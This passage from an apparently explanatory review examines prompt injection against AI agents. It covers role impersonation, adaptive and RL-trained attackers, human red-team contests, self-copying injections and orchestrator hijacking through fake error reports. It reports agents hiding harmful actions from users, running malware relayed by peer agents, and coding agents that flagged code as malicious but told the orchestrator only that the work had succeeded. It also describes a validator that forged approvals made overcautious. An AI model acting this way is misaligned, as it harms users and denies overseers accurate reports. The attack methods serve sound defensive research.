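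A linear probe could also miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. Edelman and colleagues call Ye and colleagues' probes an "inconsistent interpretability tool". They trained their own probes on whole artificial conversations of random tokens instead of single passages. The new probes identified impersonation more reliably than the best of over 100 versions of the earlier design, which makes the exact percentages from the earlier probes less trustworthy. But using the new probes, Edelman and colleagues also found that models represent successful imitations of a user as something other than tool output, which supports the main conclusion.

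It is harder to show that confusion causes attacks to succeed. Ye and colleagues changed the text and found that the role score and the success rate moved together, but the change could have affected each separately. The regression makes this less likely for the attacks on agents, though it controls only for the claimed role. A stronger test would keep the text fixed, change the activations directly, and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

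*How Language Models Choose Sides* reports a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, but with conflicting instructions instead of impersonation. A probe could predict which instruction would win with up to 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from the type and wording of the conflict alone. The researchers then shifted the model's activations while it wrote its answer. Shifting them along the average of four probes' directions raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%, which shows that a probe can predict behaviour very well without identifying what controls it.

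### Misperception or disobedience?

A model may attribute text correctly and still follow the wrong instruction. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) looked for the first mistake in the written reasoning of three models that had violated the instruction hierarchy. A model might overlook an instruction, resolve a conflict wrongly, or reason correctly and then give an answer that breaks the rule.

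The most common mistake varied by model, task and length of conversation. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed on formatting rules, it mostly resolved conflicts wrongly in short conversations and overlooked the system's instruction in long ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it mostly reasoned correctly and then broke the rule. In one safety example, the system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to reveal it. When the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions, the model wrote that its answer must not contain the code, then included the code in the pseudocode.

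Better role perception would not have prevented that leak. These tests show that misperception can't explain every failure of the hierarchy. They don't rule it out as an explanation for impersonation, because they mostly involved open conflicts between a system prompt and a user, in which nobody pretended to be someone else. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how it reached its answer.

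Evidence that models recognise forged authority and obey it anyway is weaker than it once seemed. The first version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reported that models detected a false claim of authority in 98.7% of trials and carried out the instruction in 99.3%. The revised version withdraws that interpretation. The automatic check for detection had mostly matched phrases containing a negation. Two judges reread 150 responses without knowing the earlier result, and they never both thought that the model had recognised the claim as false.

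The best evidence suggests that impersonation works because models mistake who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B who had sent various parts of a conversation. The models wrongly attributed part of a tool result to the user when it came from an injection that had fooled them, but not otherwise. If they had known the real source and obeyed anyway, they should have been able to name it. Such answers are easy to manipulate, though. When the injected text also included instructions for answering questions about its source, Gemma's wrong attributions fell from 100% to 0%, even though its activations still showed the confusion.

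### People also judge by style

People can easily tell their own thoughts from other people's speech, but they find it harder to tell who sent them a message. An employee gets emails from managers and strangers in the same inbox, and may trust one because it sounds like the manager. Phishing works for this reason, and many people recognise their bank's website by its logo without checking the address.

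The comparison with deceived employees makes role confusion less strange, but it doesn't make role tags safer. A company that expects its staff to be fooled occasionally will require a second approval for large payments, or a call to a known number. Those checks work even when an employee believes a fraudulent message, whereas a role tag provides no such check on a model that has been fooled.

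## How well do trained models hold out when the attacker adapts?

A model that has learned to recognise known attacks can do much better against a fixed list of them than against an attacker who keeps rewriting the text. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what produced the attacks, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the percentage is of attempts or of tasks.

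### Three kinds of test

A static test uses a fixed list of injections written in advance, often for older models. AgentDojo and InjecAgent supply such lists. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, so they help developers notice when a new version of a model has got worse. But developers can train on the same attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker can use attacks that aren't on the list.

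In an automated adaptive attack, a program improves its injections against the model under test. In some programs, one language model rewrites an injection, another scores how close the agent came to obeying it, and the most promising versions go into the next round. Others train the attacking model itself. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. It can mean that the attacker knows how the defence works or that the attacker can try repeatedly and learn from each response, and a demanding test allows both.

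In human red-teaming, people attack the model, usually for a prize. They find attacks that programs miss, but they are expensive and vary in skill, so the result depends partly on who participates.

### Twelve defences that failed in 2025

The best-known comparison of static and adaptive tests is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

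The researchers used existing kinds of attack that all follow the same loop: propose some injections, score them against the defended system, select the best, and update how new ones are proposed. For each defence, they chose the version of the loop they thought most likely to work. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
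|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injections | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
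| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a larger successor to SecAlign. Against the defences that rely on training, the attacking model mostly succeeded by imitating system messages, a form of role spoofing it had found by trial and error.

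Human participants did even better, succeeding 100% of the time on a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the search program. The 100% is for the group as a whole, since a scenario counted if anyone in the contest broke it.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on roughly the benchmark its inventors had used, so the table does not rank the defences against one another. They also gave the attacker large amounts of computing power and, when attacking detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. They justify this by arguing that security should not depend on the attacker lacking computing power or knowledge of the design. In their view, an evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

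Most of these defences were added to models that developers have since replaced, so the results provide little direct evidence about the leading models of 2026. One conclusion is still relevant to newer training, though. Work on image classifiers had shown that training against a fixed set of attacks fails against new ones, and that only training that keeps generating new attacks produces real robustness. OpenAI's GPT-Red took the second approach in 2026, and later studies have tested models from the generation it helped to train.

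### How to train an attacker

Several of those studies use RL-Hammer, a method that Wen and colleagues published in 2025. It applies reinforcement learning to an ordinary language model, as follows:

1. The attacking model receives a goal, such as getting an agent to forward a file, and writes a group of different injections.
2. The researchers put each injection into a tool result and run the target agent on it.
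3. An injection scores 1 if the agent carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the attacking model more likely to write injections like those that beat the group's average, and less likely to write ones like the rest.

The size of each adjustment depends on the injection's advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here *r* is the injection's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. If two injections out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces the rare successes.

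The attacking model needs only to send text to the target and see how it responds. Once trained, it can write injections for goals it has never seen, whereas a search program has to start again for each new goal.

If every injection fails, all the scores are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If each injection succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group of *K* injections contains both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ. For groups of eight, that is about 57% when *s* is 10%, but only 0.8% when *s* is 0.1%.

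RL-Hammer trains the attacking model against an easy target and a hard one at the same time, so there is usually some success to learn from. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the attacking model's output varied while successes are rare, and gives those successes extra weight.

### Models that look equally safe on a static test

In October 2026, Shilov, Yang and colleagues compared static and trained attacks on InjecAgent in *Heads of Security*. They used RL-Hammer to train a small Llama model to attack each target, then tested these attackers on goals held out of training. "Strongest attacker" in the table includes attackers trained against other models.

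| Target | Static attacks | Attacker trained on undefended version | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0% | 27% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | – | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 4% | 82% |

The first three models score identically on the static test, but a trained attacker succeeds almost every time against one and about a third of the time against another. GPT-5.6 Luna is clearly the most robust of the three, so a developer choosing between them on the static result would miss a large difference.

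The SecAlign rows also show how much the attack success rate depends on whether the attacker adapts. SecAlign cut the rate on Llama from 99% to 4% when the attacker had practised on the undefended model. When the attacker practised on the SecAlign version, the rate rose to 82%. Shilov and colleagues ran these tests to compare SecAlign with their own defence, but their finding agrees with that of Nasr and colleagues, who used a different benchmark and a different kind of attack and measured 96% for Meta-SecAlign.

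A lower attack success rate may just mean a weaker attacker. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains its attacker differently, reports a success rate of 21.88% against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, where handwritten templates failed completely. The 21.88% figure alone would make the model look several times safer than it is.

### Working up to a frontier model

This kind of attacker can fail against frontier models because it never gets a first success to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained RL-Hammer and PISmith attackers directly against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and both methods scored 0%. The researchers then trained a single attacker, a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters, against a sequence of increasingly robust models, moving on only when it sometimes succeeded against the next one.

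The test was AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in shopping, daily life and the software site GitHub. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of ten injections worked.

| Models the attacker trained against, in order | Success against Luna | Success against Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | – |
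| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The attacker's success depended heavily on which models it trained against first. GPT-4o-mini was too easy a target to prepare it for Luna, and training on GPT-5-nano alone did not prepare it for Terra. A developer who saw only the first row could reasonably have concluded that Luna and Terra were immune to trained attackers.

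The attacker trained only on the GitHub cases, which are also part of the test, so the overall figures somewhat overstate its success. Against Terra, it succeeded in 58.3% of the GitHub cases, 45.0% of the daily-life cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases. It also had a 47.3% success rate against GPT-6 Luna, a later model it had never trained against.

A single injection worked on Terra 18.3% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts worked in 45.0% of cases. If attempts were independent, that second figure would be about 87%, so assuming independence overstates the danger here. Terra's weaknesses are evidently concentrated in some tasks, and more attempts from the same attacker help less on the others.

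The 0% for RL-Hammer against Luna seems to contradict the 36% that Shilov and colleagues found. The two studies used different benchmarks and different easy targets (Llama-3.1-8B in the first, GPT-OSS-20B in the second). Because the results are so sensitive to the choice of easy target, that difference could explain much of the gap.

### What several hundred people found

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest for human attackers with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, for $40,000 in prizes. The scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply to the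 user concealed it.

Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, with at least one success against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 looks less secure when counted by scenario, since participants broke it in 13 of 37, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates are also lower because an attack counted only if the agent's reply concealed it. The most robust models took the harmful action in roughly 1–3% of attempts, but more than half of those attacks did not count because the reply revealed them.

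Participants kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so they were not running out of ideas. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Fake reasoning succeeded in 4.3% of attempts, the highest rate among the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, even though most of the models had their own reasoning switched off.

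Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but attacks that beat the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on would therefore do best to develop attacks against a strong one.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest with newer models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, further rounds ran until August 2026, followed by a three-week public bounty for attacks on commercial agent products.

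### How much can a real attacker adapt?

Contestants saw the conversation up to the point of the injection, knew the exact action they needed, and got immediate feedback. Whoever planted the request on the conference venue's page can't see the conversation, doesn't know the office system's prompt, its tools, or the exact action needed, and learns whether the attack worked only if the files arrive. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within one turn.

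That is true of the information their contestants had, but a more skilled or persistent attacker could still beat their rates. Attackers can also partly make up for the lack of feedback by paying for access to the same model, building a rough copy of an office assistant, and refining the text in private before publishing it. The results on transfer suggest that the copy doesn't have to be exact.

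Attackers also need less and less compute to rehearse. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an attacking program that needs no training and uses about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt. It succeeded in 68.2% of AgentDojo's scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model.

### More attacks can make worse training data

Developers run these attacks partly to collect training examples, and they assume that a better attacker produces better examples. He et al. tested this assumption by collecting successful injections with PISmith and RL-Hammer, retraining models on each collection, and attacking the retrained models in three new ways.

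Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the 560 training tasks and produced 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections, the most successful of the three new attacks worked 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a news report on the study, says that the bigger collection left agents "easier to hijack". The comparison is with agents trained on the smaller collection, not with agents that had no such training. The test was also small and deliberately hard. Its 40 tasks were ones where, Zorz notes, simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The bigger collection did worse in three of four set-ups, but in two of those the gap was only one or two tasks, so the result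 rests mostly on the third, where the gap was 19 tasks against 11.

The proposed explanation is still plausible. An attacking model that finds one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn its reward by rewording that trick thousands of times. The agent then learns to resist that one trick very well. Both tools include measures to encourage varied attacks, but these track wording rather than the underlying method.

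He and colleagues built PIPETTE to reward new methods instead. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and the system breaks these descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies. It then scores how fully the dictionary explains each new injection, from 0 to 1. A successful injection earns a bonus of 1 minus that score, so a reworded version of a known strategy gets almost no bonus.

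When attackers had around 250 attempts, agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks gave in on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original. By contrast, the standard methods had cut Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 40% to between 15% and 30%. These are strong results for such small models, but the attackers in the initial comparison also ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters. A better model might find strategies missing from the dictionary.

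### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from coverage of those cards by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder, in its articles *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
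|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
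| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.0% |

A single number can't describe how well a model resists attacks, because resistance can vary with the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a screen, attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts. Safeguards outside the model helped, though attackers still succeeded more than half the time.

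For browser agents, The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, though added safeguards may have contributed to that result. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the success rate falls to "~0" when the company combines the model with injection probes and Claude Code's automatic approval mode. That rate describes the whole product, so training accounts for only part of it.

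The table's rows may not be directly comparable. The Gray Swan tests for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 may have used different attacks, and the coding percentages for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 could be shares of attempts or of scenarios, which are very different measures. Within each test, though, the improvement is large. Fable 5's rate in coding is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, and the general rate fell by almost two-thirds with Opus 5.

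Comparable figures for the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models are hard to find. OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol, a 2.87% failure rate on indirect injections, is in the same range as the 2.0% for Opus 5, but the tests differ.

The best models of 2026 resist most injections that would have worked a year earlier, though by the laboratories' own measurements about 2–3% still get through. Outside researchers using a trained attacker have found much higher success rates on other recent models: 36% and 94% for GPT-5.6 Luna in two different tests, 45% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 47% for GPT-6 Luna. The difference could be partly because Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol are more robust than those models, and partly because the laboratories tested with weaker attacks. Training an attacker in stages against Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol, as Yin and colleagues did for Terra, would help separate these explanations.

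## What changes when agents take messages from one another?

Most of the tests in the previous section gave hostile text directly to one agent. In a multi-agent system, many agents receive only another agent's account of that text, and their job is to act on messages from other agents.

An agent can usually treat everything on a web page as information rather than instructions, with little loss. A message from another agent is harder to classify because it often contains both information and legitimate instructions. No standard role specifies how far to trust such a message, and each agent that passes it on can erase the record of where its contents came from.

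### One hand-over in the office system

Suppose the web-reading agent reports to the orchestrator that the deposit is not refundable, that the cancellation terms are in a separate document that someone needs to download, and that the venue can't confirm a booking until it receives the user's files at an outside address.

The orchestrator should put the deposit in the summary, arrange the download of the cancellation terms and ignore the request for files. But the deposit and both requests arrive in one tool result, in the web-reading agent's words. If the orchestrator ignored every request in a tool result, it would never fetch the cancellation terms. It therefore has to judge whether each request serves the user's task, and an attacker can word a request so that it appears to serve that task.

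The harness could use a tool tag to distinguish the page's words from everyone else's until the agent wrote its report. If the harness had also put a symbol between the page's words to mark them as untrusted, the agent would probably have dropped the symbols when it rewrote the text. The rewritten request may also sound like an assistant's writing, which matters because models often use style to identify the speaker.

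Hand-overs between agents can also help the defender. The web-reading agent might omit or garble the attacker's request in its report, so the attacker needs text that still works after it is summarized.

Agents could check everything they hear from each other as a precaution, but this has a drawback. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a game in which agents could spend part of a limited budget on verifying their teammates. Among six frontier models, the one that never came to trust its teammates lost every scenario involving adversity. Misplaced trust caused almost none of its losses, and 99% of its deaths in the game came from a penalty for indecision. The designers chose the size of that penalty, so the result shows that constant checking can be a losing strategy, but not how much it would harm an office.

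### Injections that copy themselves

Early researchers asked whether an attacker could write text that survives being passed between several agents. Greshake and colleagues had anticipated worms that spread between different people's email assistants. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an injection could spread similarly between agents in a single system.

Their injection told each agent to abandon its original task, assigned jobs to agents according to their tools, and included a running note where agents could add stolen data. It also asked each agent to repeat the whole injection in its output. The agent copied it word for word, so the attack didn't depend on a summary preserving the request.

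Lee and Tiwari tested this on simulated chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. One agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the agents after it planned, summarised, edited and wrote. They used attacks meant to pass scams, malicious links or manipulated content to the user. A separate test of data theft required a reading agent, a database agent and a coding agent to cooperate. For comparison, they also used an injection that did not copy itself.

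In attacks other than data theft, when agents could see the full message history, the self-copying version was about 14% more successful than the ordinary version on GPT-4o and 209% more successful on GPT-3.5. It was slightly worse at stealing data in longer chains, probably because copying gave every agent an extra task. When agents could see only part of the history, the self-copying version became about 20% less successful, but the ordinary version rarely got past the second agent. Limiting the history agents could see therefore hindered the attack but did not contain it.

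GPT-4o was more vulnerable overall than GPT-3.5, although it was better at recognising the attack. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injection in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 9%. GPT-3.5 more often failed because it copied the injection badly or did nothing useful with it.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of GPT-4o agents who talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The infection reached all 10 agents in a small town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in a larger one after about 11. (If every agent has one conversation per turn, the number infected can at most double each time, so 50 agents need at least six turns.)

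The infection's spread depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a language model assigned from 1 to 10. The injection asked that model for the top score. On GPT-4o, this request raised the injection's average score from 1.94 to 10, and without it the infection soon died out. The attacker could influence what agents remembered because the model scoring the memories also read the attacker's text.

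Lee and Tiwari tested a defence that puts the sending agent's name in front of every message, in effect a plain-text role tag for agents. On its own, this cut the attack success rate by only 5%. Inserting a symbol between words, as in datamarking, stopped every attack at first, but 76% of attacks succeeded once the researchers wrote one to counter it. The two measures together stopped every attack tried. But the attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari pointed out that automatically generated attacks can beat such defences. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later defeated similar marking, so the perfect result probably doesn't show how well the combination would withstand a determined attacker.

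### Hijacking the orchestrator with a false report

An injection doesn't need to copy itself if it can make an agent report something that leads the orchestrator to do the attacker's work. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish between the content that agents produce and the status reports they send about their progress. Orchestrators use errors and other status reports to decide which agent should act next. The attack imitates one of these reports:

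1. The user asks the system to open a file or a web page.
2. The orchestrator passes the job to an agent that reads files or pages.
3. That agent finds what looks like an error message, claiming that the only way to see the content is to run it as a program.
4. The agent reports the apparent error to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator looks for a way round the problem and tells a code-running agent to run the program, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

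Each agent does roughly what its designers intended. The reading agent describes what it found, the orchestrator solves a problem, and the code-running agent follows the orchestrator's instructions. Triedman and colleagues call this a case of the confused deputy.

The attack was tested on three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT), using two OpenAI models and two Google models. A malicious web page succeeded 45–64% of the time on average, depending on the orchestrator, compared with 0–1% for standard injections. The stated averages may be too low, since the results for individual models in the same table average 49–77%.

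GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when the user asked directly, but systems running on GPT-4o ran it in 58–90% of trials when the request came through the web page and the orchestrator. The contrast is weaker for the two Gemini 1.5 models, which ran the code about 40% of the time when asked directly.

Agents also dropped warnings when they handed work to one another. In several CrewAI trials, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but told the orchestrator only that the work had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the agent to run the code. In an AutoGen trial, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote it instead, with a note not to run it, and another agent ran it. One agent's refusal therefore doesn't protect a system if the orchestrator treats the refusal as an obstacle to get around.

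Triedman and colleagues conclude that these systems lack the trust model that operating systems and web browsers have. This conclusion is about how the frameworks pass messages, which a better language model would not change. The success rates are mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced all four language models tested.

### Do models obey a peer when they would refuse a user?

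*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports that models will obey another agent even when they refuse the same request from a person. The researchers gave 18 models access to a computer's command line and tried three ways of getting them to install malware.

| Route of the malicious command | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| A direct request from the user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
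| Hidden text in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| A request from another agent that had read the document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and one version of Llama 4 did not run the malware when the command came from the document, and the Llama 4 version also refused the direct request. All three ran it when another agent passed the command on, without any persuasion.

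This is weaker evidence of special trust in other agents than the headline suggests. A model counted as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts worked, which hides differences in how often each route succeeded. Only one model refused the user and obeyed a peer. The experiment changed both the sender and the receiving agent's job. The agent that received the peer's request existed solely to carry out such requests, so it may have obeyed because of its job and might have obeyed a user too. A better test would keep the job and the command the same and change only the stated sender.

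*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite problem. In its experiment, one agent researched a task, a validator approved or rejected it, and an executor carried it out. The research agent retrieved a document with a forged claim that the task already had approval, and passed a summary to the validator without naming the source. The validator, running on Gemma 4 31B, never approved an unsafe task because of the claim. Instead, the claim made it too cautious, and it wrongly blocked about half of the safe tasks (59% in one set-up and 49% in another).

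When Safin and colleagues let a validator read forged approvals, it blocked 49% of safe tasks, which would satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop the work. Using another model call to remove the forged approvals first cut that share to 7%. But the validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, perhaps because it no longer had an obvious reason for suspicion. Separate checks in the executor stopped those tasks from going ahead.

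### Fourteen routes through a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared attacks between agents with attacks from outside. Their test system analysed financial documents with an orchestrator and five other agents, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. They identified 14 attack routes and tried 50 injections on each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

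Three routes used the user's input and four used tool output. Another four used messages between agents, for example by imitating the format of a system message or by getting an agent to delegate work to the wrong agent. The last three corrupted the orchestrator's coordination, for instance by preventing it from ending a compromised task. Paul and Nandy tested four defences separately and then together.

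| Defence | User input | Tool output | Between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in system prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks on text entering or leaving each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limits on each agent's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
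| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Attacks succeeded more often through tool output (43%) than through messages between agents (31%). An outsider would often need both, first fooling an agent with a document and then getting that agent to mislead another. If the two steps were independent, both would succeed about 13% of the time. This is a rough illustration, but it fits Lee and Tiwari's finding that attacks become harder when they have to pass through every agent in turn.

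The checks on text, which looked for instructions in every message at every agent's boundary, cut successful attacks through tool output by 78% but made no difference to attacks between agents. Paul and Nandy don't explain this. The reason may be that instructions stand out in a financial document but are normal in a message from another agent, so detecting them there doesn't show which ones are malicious.

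Limiting agents' tools stopped every attempt to use a tool an agent wasn't supposed to have. It was less effective against attacks in general, because an agent can also cause harm with the tools it needs for its job. For instance, the mail agent in the office example must be able to send email.

Paul and Nandy give an overall success rate of 31.2% before the defences and 4.2% after all four. Weighting the table's first row by the number of routes in each category gives 31.2%, but the same calculation for the last row gives 3.2%. This small discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of the defences.

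Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all long since superseded, and reported the highest of the three models' figures for each route, so the baseline looks worse than it would for any one of them. The defences probably look better than they should, because Paul and Nandy revised their injections to get past the system prompts but not the four defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

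### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that software computes from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a matching code for an altered or new message. If someone gained access to the channel between the office agents, signing would prevent them from posing as the orchestrator.

Signing messages would not stop the request on the venue's page. The orchestrator itself writes the task for the mail agent, so the harness gives it a valid signature. That signature proves that the orchestrator sent the task, but not that the orchestrator was uncompromised.

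The fall from 31% to 2.8% in Paul and Nandy's test is therefore puzzling. In one of their routes between agents, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own response, which the system would presumably sign like any other. The signed messages also listed everyone who had contributed to them, which may have helped receiving agents reject some. Or the researchers may have inserted attack messages directly into the channel, without valid signatures. The published results don't separate these explanations.

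Safin and colleagues tested signatures against an attacker who controlled a trusted agent and its key. They replaced the validator with a short program that approved all 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and signed each approval. A signature shows where an approval came from but not whether the action is permitted, so when the executor checked only the signature, all 24 unsafe tasks went ahead, as they did with no protection. When the executor instead checked each action against an independent policy, none of them did.

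The researchers ran this comparison only once, and the policy used their own labels of which tasks were unsafe, so its perfect score was almost guaranteed. In a further test of the full system, a handwritten list of permitted actions also stopped every unsafe task without using those labels. But the same team wrote both the list and the tasks, and real permissions would be harder to specify. The result for signatures doesn't depend on the policy's quality, because anyone who controls a signing agent can get valid signatures for whatever they want.

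### Keeping agents' inputs apart

Some systems have no messages between agents to protect, because a single model call reads every agent's input and chooses every agent's action. In August 2026, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi studied such a system in *When Prompts Control Robots*, using simulated kitchen robots that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Two robots, Alice and Bob, had to put food in a fridge. The researchers added a false notice to Alice's observations, claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be broken. Bob's observations contained nothing unusual.

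When the robots shared a call, Bob took part in the breaking in all five runs, and in three of five when the researchers repeated the test. When each robot had its own call, Bob did so in none of five runs. The difference between three in five and none in five could be chance, but that is unlikely given the first set of runs and a three-robot version in which the attack again failed to spread.

Separate calls did not protect Alice, because she still read the notice. On average, the robots broke 50% of the two objects the attacker wanted broken, down from 90% with a shared call. Alice also made more attempts (4.4 per run, up from 0.8) because she could not leave the job to Bob.

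When the researchers put the notice in Bob's observations instead, Alice was never affected. They think this is because the model chose Alice's action before it reached Bob's observations. That doesn't fit their description of the system, in which the model reads everything before it writes any action. A simpler explanation is that the model tended to assign the breaking to whichever robot came later in the list, since Bob did most of it even when both robots received the notice. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend putting agents that read untrusted text last in a shared prompt, but that defence would be fragile if it depends on how one model divides up work.

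The robots also shared a memory, which gave the attack another route. The researchers tried 12 versions of the notice against the separate calls. The most successful said that the egg was contaminating the food Bob was carrying, which made breaking it seem part of Bob's task. Alice's call wrote this claim into the shared memory in all five runs, and it reappeared in Bob's reasoning in four. Bob broke the egg in only one run, after finishing the assigned work.

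These are small numbers from one old model in one kitchen, but they show the limits of separation. The office agents already have separate contexts, so an injection can't spread through a shared call. It can still spread through messages and any notes the agents share.

### A case in a deployed product

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support requests and other internal work. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that one agent in Now Assist, a ServiceNow AI product, could get another to carry out an attacker's instructions (The Hacker News, November 2025).

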